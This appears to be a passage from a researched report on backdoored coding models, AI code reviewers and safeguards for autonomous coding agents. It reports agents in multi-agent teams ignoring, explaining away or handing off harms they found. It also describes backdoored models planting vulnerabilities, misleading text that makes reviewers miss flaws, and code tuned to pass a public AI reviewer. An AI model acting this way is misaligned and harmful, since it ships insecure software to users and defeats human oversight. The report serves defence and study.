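Projects did not adopt 83.4% of AI suggestions, but that doesn't mean all of those suggestions were wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of them and found that 28.7% were incorrect. In another 24.0%, the developers had fixed the code in a different way, so the AI reviewer may well have found a real problem. In 11.2%, someone claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching change. A correct warning about a planted flaw could also be ignored or left unfixed.

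This data includes only 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed code from an agent's own account. In 94% of them, the agent was reviewing its own code. The sample is small and a year old, but it suggests that people who use an agent as a reviewer don't necessarily pick a different agent from the one that wrote the code.

*SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests and compared their comments with the problems that human reviewers had raised. No model found more than 31% of those problems. All eight did worse when given more of the surrounding code, which is discouraging because some flaws can be recognized only in the context of the whole project. However, the benchmark gives no credit for real problems that the human reviewers missed, so it can't show whether a model is better than people at finding vulnerabilities.

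### How well AI finds flaws that someone has planted

AI systems can do very well when their only job is to find vulnerabilities. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems searched real open-source software to which the organisers had added 63 flaws. Ghanem reports that the systems found 54 of them (86%) without human help. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The average cost was about $152 per task, which is cheap for a security audit but a lot to spend on every small pull request.

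Models have improved a lot since then, so the strongest current ones would probably find more. But the organisers didn't choose flaws to get past a particular model, and the systems were set up to look for vulnerabilities. An ordinary AI reviewer also has to comment on style, tests and design, often after seeing only the changed lines.

Some detection scores are also less impressive than they look. In *AttackonCTF* (2026), four AI detectors found 75.0% to 83.3% of the flaws inserted into hardware designs, but they had access to the original, clean designs, and no clean version exists when an agent writes new code. The researchers doubted that the results showed real security analysis, since the models could have been comparing the two versions.

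The text around the code can also mislead a reviewer. According to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), attackers could make most of the tested models miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities those models had previously detected, for example by forging details about who wrote a change. A poisoned agent writes its own commit messages and comments, so it could supply misleading text itself.

False alarms are a problem too. The AI auditor in Wang and Mannby's experiment reported a hidden policy almost as often for the clean model as for the poisoned one. A team that received so many false warnings would soon ignore them.

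### Why adding more agents may not add more checking

When several agents split the work, none of them may check the whole program. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them.

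The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases than single agents' programs, and using a stronger model didn't reliably make a team safer. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

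Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to "diffusion of responsibility". Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they did find a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 3.9 points. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

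Adding review didn't reliably help, whether each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system didn't work any more consistently. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with the power to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

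The experiment used only Claude models and didn't involve planted vulnerabilities. Any agent that ran the finished program could also see the safety problem, whereas running a program wouldn't reveal a weak cipher mode. But the same habit could affect security reviews. If each agent reviews only its own module, there may be no agent responsible for catching a missing permission check between two modules.

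### Will strong AI reviewers outperform people?

There is a good case that AI reviewers will be able to replace human ones, at least if the standard is the review that most code gets. People miss many subtle flaws, such as the weak password algorithm in *Less is More*. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change, and fatigue doesn't make it overlook security problems. It also only has to improve on the alternative, which for much agent-written code is no review at all.

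The main objection is that the writer and the reviewer may share blind spots. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested how often programs by different models fail together. They collected 48 programs written to the same specification, using five harnesses, three programming languages and models from several companies, and ran them all on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

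Using several programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems. According to Ghanem, it found that combining five models gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Both experiments compared how models write code, so they are indirect evidence about whether one model would notice another's mistakes.

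Ghanem proposes measuring the problem directly with a ratio,

ρ = (reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws) / (reviewer's miss rate on flaws from elsewhere).

If ρ is 1, the reviewer catches that writer's flaws as well as it catches other people's. If ρ is above 1, tests on other people's flaws overstate how well it catches the writer's. The systems in the DARPA contest missed 9 of 63 flaws, or 14%. If ρ were 3, a reviewer that good would miss 43% of the writer's flaws. In *Less is More*, uninstructed people missed 79%, and people told to look for security problems missed 39%. The two tests used very different flaws, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that shared blind spots could weaken an AI reviewer a lot without making it worse than ordinary human review.

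Whether a reviewer model shares the coding model's backdoor depends partly on how the attacker introduced it. If someone tampered with a downloaded checkpoint, a reviewer from an unrelated model family probably doesn't have the same backdoor. But if the attacker planted files in public code, the coding model and the reviewer may both have trained on them. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studied backdoors that arise by accident from biased training data and found that they can transfer between code models that share data, architecture or learned knowledge. Even a reviewer from a different company could treat the insecure code as normal if it had trained on the same poisoned files.

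An attacker can also test flawed code against an AI reviewer before submitting it. A human maintainer would usually become suspicious after a few attempts, but with a publicly available model, the attacker can privately try thousands of variations and plant one that the model consistently approves. That variation would have a good chance of passing review in every project that uses the same AI reviewer, whereas human reviewers at different companies have different habits and knowledge.

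## Which safeguards limit the damage when nobody checks each step?

A team that lets an agent work without human review needs separate safeguards against malicious commands and planted vulnerabilities. Isolation, narrow permissions and network limits can contain the damage from a malicious command, while security testing before release can catch a planted vulnerability.

| Safeguard | Malicious command during the task | Vulnerability in the finished product |
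|---|---|---|
| Isolating the agent's commands | Limits what the command can read or change | No effect |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limits what a thief can do, and for how long | No effect |
| Restricted network access | Blocks most ways of sending out stolen data | No effect |
| Security testing before release | Too late | Can catch known kinds of flaw |
| Human review of selected files | Usually too late | Can catch flaws in those files |

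### How isolation works in current agents

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program. If a command inside it tries to write to a forbidden folder, the operating system blocks the write. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so a sandbox is useful against a poisoned model.

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Commands can write only to the project's folder and temporary directories, and they have no network access. The agent has to ask before going beyond these limits. The folder that holds the project's git history is read-only.

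Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Once the user turns it on, commands can write to roughly the same places as in Codex and need approval for each new internet address. They can still read almost the whole disk, including files with passwords, unless the user blocks those files. The sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude's file-editing tools. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has configured it to stop.

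Other agents vary just as much. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of 11 systems, found that the open-source agent OpenCode had no sandbox as of July. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 harnesses for ten kinds of protection each. It confirmed 205 protections out of a possible 400, and users had to switch on about half of those 205 themselves.

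Codex's defaults should stop two of the three *Kerkoporta* payloads by blocking network access and changes outside the project. The remote-control payload needs a network connection, and the one that reports terminal commands has to change a startup file outside the project. The defaults don't stop the third payload, which deletes the project folder, because an agent that can edit a project can also delete its files. Committed work should survive because the git history is read-only, but the user would lose anything uncommitted.

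### Limiting the network and credentials

GitHub runs its Copilot cloud agent on its own servers, behind a firewall that is on by default. The standard settings let the agent download packages from common registries. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that lists the address and the command that tried to reach it. This can alert a reviewer to a command that doesn't show up in the code. GitHub cautions that the firewall doesn't cover setup steps or separately connected tools, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

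Limiting an agent to approved addresses doesn't guarantee that the data it sends there is harmless. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested an agent that had to upload status reports. A strict sandbox prevented all the harm they measured, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary tasks in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. When they let a separate program forward requests to the approved service, the uploads worked again, but some included secrets.

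Malicious code can't steal credentials that are kept out of the agent's environment. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase uses the network and any secrets to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. Claude Code's sandbox can instead give commands a placeholder for a credential. A program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real credential, but only in requests to approved addresses. This protects only the credentials that the user lists.

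The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, published by the security nonprofit OWASP, recommends credentials that cover only the current task and soon expire. In the Cline case, someone used an exposed token eight days after the flaw became public. A token that expired within a day would probably have been useless by then, though the short lifetime would not have stopped a payload that used the token immediately.

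Permissions can also limit what an agent does with its own account. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent can push code only to branches whose names start with "copilot/", not to the main version of the project. Automated workflows don't start until someone with write access approves them. The person who requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request, so if the project requires approval, someone else has to give it.

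### What the restrictions achieve and cost

Zhu, Huang and colleagues also tested protections on 23 coding tasks in six harnesses, all running GLM-5.2. They planted malicious content in the files, tools and services that the agents used, then compared the results with each protection on and off.

| Setting | Attack success when off | Attack success when on | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
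| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | Down 24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | Down 34.0 points |
| Automatic approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | Up |

Network isolation stopped nearly every attack that depended on network access, but also blocked tasks that legitimately needed the internet. The 29.2% for automatic approval probably reflects requests that nobody granted because the runs were automated, whereas real users approve most requests. Blocking a list of dangerous commands also reduced attacks, and agents completed slightly more of their tasks.

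Nobody had tampered with the model in these tests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) assumes that the agent itself might be hostile, which is closer to the case of a poisoned model. In Jing's system, fixed rules check each action before a separate program executes it, and each approval works only once and only for the exact file that the rules checked. Dangerous actions succeeded 30.8% of the time without an operating-system sandbox and 7.7% with one. The full system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

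The 7.7% figure comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks in the real sandbox, 7.6% succeeded, though the two methods often gave different results for which attacks succeeded.

Telling a model to ask before doing anything dangerous worked far worse. Three models given this instruction still allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations Jing gave them. A harness's own permission settings can fail too. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that the settings tested in four coding agents stopped none of the malicious actions researchers inserted between the model and the harness.

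In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how strict security affected 12 models on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest policy allowed access only to listed internet addresses, made most of the disk read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the policy.

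For the cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate fell by 18.0 percentage points, and removing administrator rights alone accounted for 15.3 of those points. A team could therefore find that one restriction causes most of the drop and the others cause little. Most of the extra failures were wrong solutions or runs that timed out, so a team might pay for a long session before learning that a restriction had caused the problem.

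Setting up a sandbox also takes work. Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Docker, a common tool for packaging programs, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database clients can't connect from it. A user can let these tools run outside the sandbox, but the tools then have the user's full access. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets it reach expected addresses and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to *Running Codex safely*.

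Auto mode in Claude Code needs less setup because a classifier judges each action, but the classifier makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic then improved it, cutting the share of cases it missed from 12% to 7%. A team can also use the sandbox with the classifier to limit the damage when the classifier is wrong.

### Testing before release

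Since June 2026, GitHub has automatically scanned code that outside agents such as Claude and Codex write on its platform. According to *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), GitHub runs CodeQL, checks new dependencies against a list of known vulnerabilities and searches for exposed secrets. These checks could catch many flaws like those in *Poison with Style*, but they probably wouldn't catch missing permission rules.

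Tests can cover some of those rules, but not if the agent weakens the tests. OWASP recommends that people write the tests for logins, permissions and encryption themselves, and that automated checks flag any pull request in which an agent deletes a test.

### What a buyer can learn about a downloaded model

Someone who downloads a checkpoint can usually see who published it, which model it was based on and what the publisher says about its training data. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file, can confirm that the download matches what the publisher released. None of this shows whether the publisher trained a backdoor into the model.

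Good benchmark scores don't show that a coding model has no backdoor. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If a trigger appears in one ordinary task in 100,000, the chance that it appears anywhere in the benchmark is about 0.5%. Even if it did appear, a payload that runs alongside the task might not affect the score, because the benchmark measures whether the agent solved the problem.

A poisoned model can also score better than a clean one, as the smaller *Kerkoporta* model did on TerminalBench-Lite. Syros and colleagues point out that this gives victims a reason to choose the poisoned one. An attacker could truthfully advertise the model as better at coding.

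Downloading a model from its original developer, instead of a stranger's modified version, removes one party who could have tampered with it, but the original training data may still include poisoned public code. Further training may not remove a backdoor either, since the *Kerkoporta* backdoor survived it. The safest course is to treat an unfamiliar checkpoint like any other untrusted program and run it in a sandbox without valuable credentials. The buyer would still need to check the code it writes.

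### Keeping model-written code out of training data

Labels on agent-written commits would let a model developer leave that code out of the next training set. Copilot cloud agent has signed all its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). The signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since, but a poisoned agent would sign a planted vulnerability too.

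In the earlier formula for the feedback loop, a planted flaw can sustain itself only if a·s·k is at least 1. Removing labelled code lowers a, the share of training code that models wrote. If a fraction m of model-written code has a label and the developer removes all of it, the new share is

a′ = a(1 − m) / (1 − a·m).

The table uses the earlier example in which models write 30% of the code, review removes nothing (s = 1) and k is 4.

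| Model-written code with a label | Model-written share after filtering | a′·s·k |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 1.20 |
| 25% | 24.3% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 17.6% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 4.1% | 0.16 |

Even partial labelling could stop the flaw from spreading in this example. With k = 10, though, labelling half the code would leave the value at 1.76, and the flaw would keep spreading. The calculation also assumes that labelled and unlabelled code are equally likely to contain the flaw. If the poisoned model runs in a tool that doesn't label its output, filtering out labelled code removes clean code and leaves the poisoned code in the data.

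A developer can therefore infer very little from a missing signature. The commit could come from a person, from an agent that doesn't sign its work, or from someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer. Khosravani and Mockus found that even agents that leave traces are easy to undercount. Filtering by label also can't remove files that an attacker wrote by hand, and it discards a lot of good code.

Filtering out code that looks vulnerable would lower s instead, and it doesn't require knowing who wrote the code. But vulnerability detectors are trained on unreliable examples. Nong and colleagues report that fewer than 60% of the labels in some widely used datasets are accurate, and that detectors lose more than half their accuracy on real-world code.

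A developer could also keep a trusted archive of code from before language models were in common use. If the archive makes up a fraction b of every training set, the growth factor becomes (1 − b)·a·s·k. If half the training data came from the archive, the 1.20 in the table would fall to 0.60. The archive would need to be a copy saved at the time, because anyone can backdate a commit.

Old code can also be flawed, like the JavaScript file server people had been copying since 2010, and may contain files an attacker planted years ago. It also lacks examples of newer libraries. OWASP warns that models already suggest outdated packages with known vulnerabilities, and a larger share of old code could make this worse. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an archive, or filtering by origin, slows the spread of a planted vulnerability.

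### Reading only the riskiest changes

A team that can't read everything could have people review only changes to authentication, dependencies, build scripts and the handling of secrets. Mistakes there can do a lot of damage, and build scripts often run automatically with high privileges. GitHub projects can use a CODEOWNERS file to send changes in chosen files to particular reviewers. OWASP recommends this for build and deployment files and for the instruction files that agents read.

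Reviewers with fewer changes to read can also look at each one specifically for security problems. In *Less is More*, telling reviewers to do this raised the share who found the weak password algorithm from 21% to 61%.

Reviewing only selected files can miss planted flaws, because they can be in any file. An ordinary search page can contain SQL injection, and a function that exports reports can encrypt data in the insecure ECB mode. Rules that select files by name are especially likely to miss broken access control, because the missing check often belongs in the code for an ordinary page. If half of all planted flaws were in the selected files and reviewers found 61% of those, about 70% of all planted flaws would still get through. OWASP advises people to review every file in an agent's pull request.

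Having people review a random sample of the other changes too would help catch a flaw that the agent repeats. Suppose they read 10% of the other changes and recognise the flaw 61% of the time. They would catch a single copy about 6% of the time, but at least one of 20 independent copies about 72% of the time. The team could then search for the rest and investigate the model. The 72% figure would be lower if the same few people did all the reading, since a reviewer who doesn't know that ECB is weak would miss every copy.
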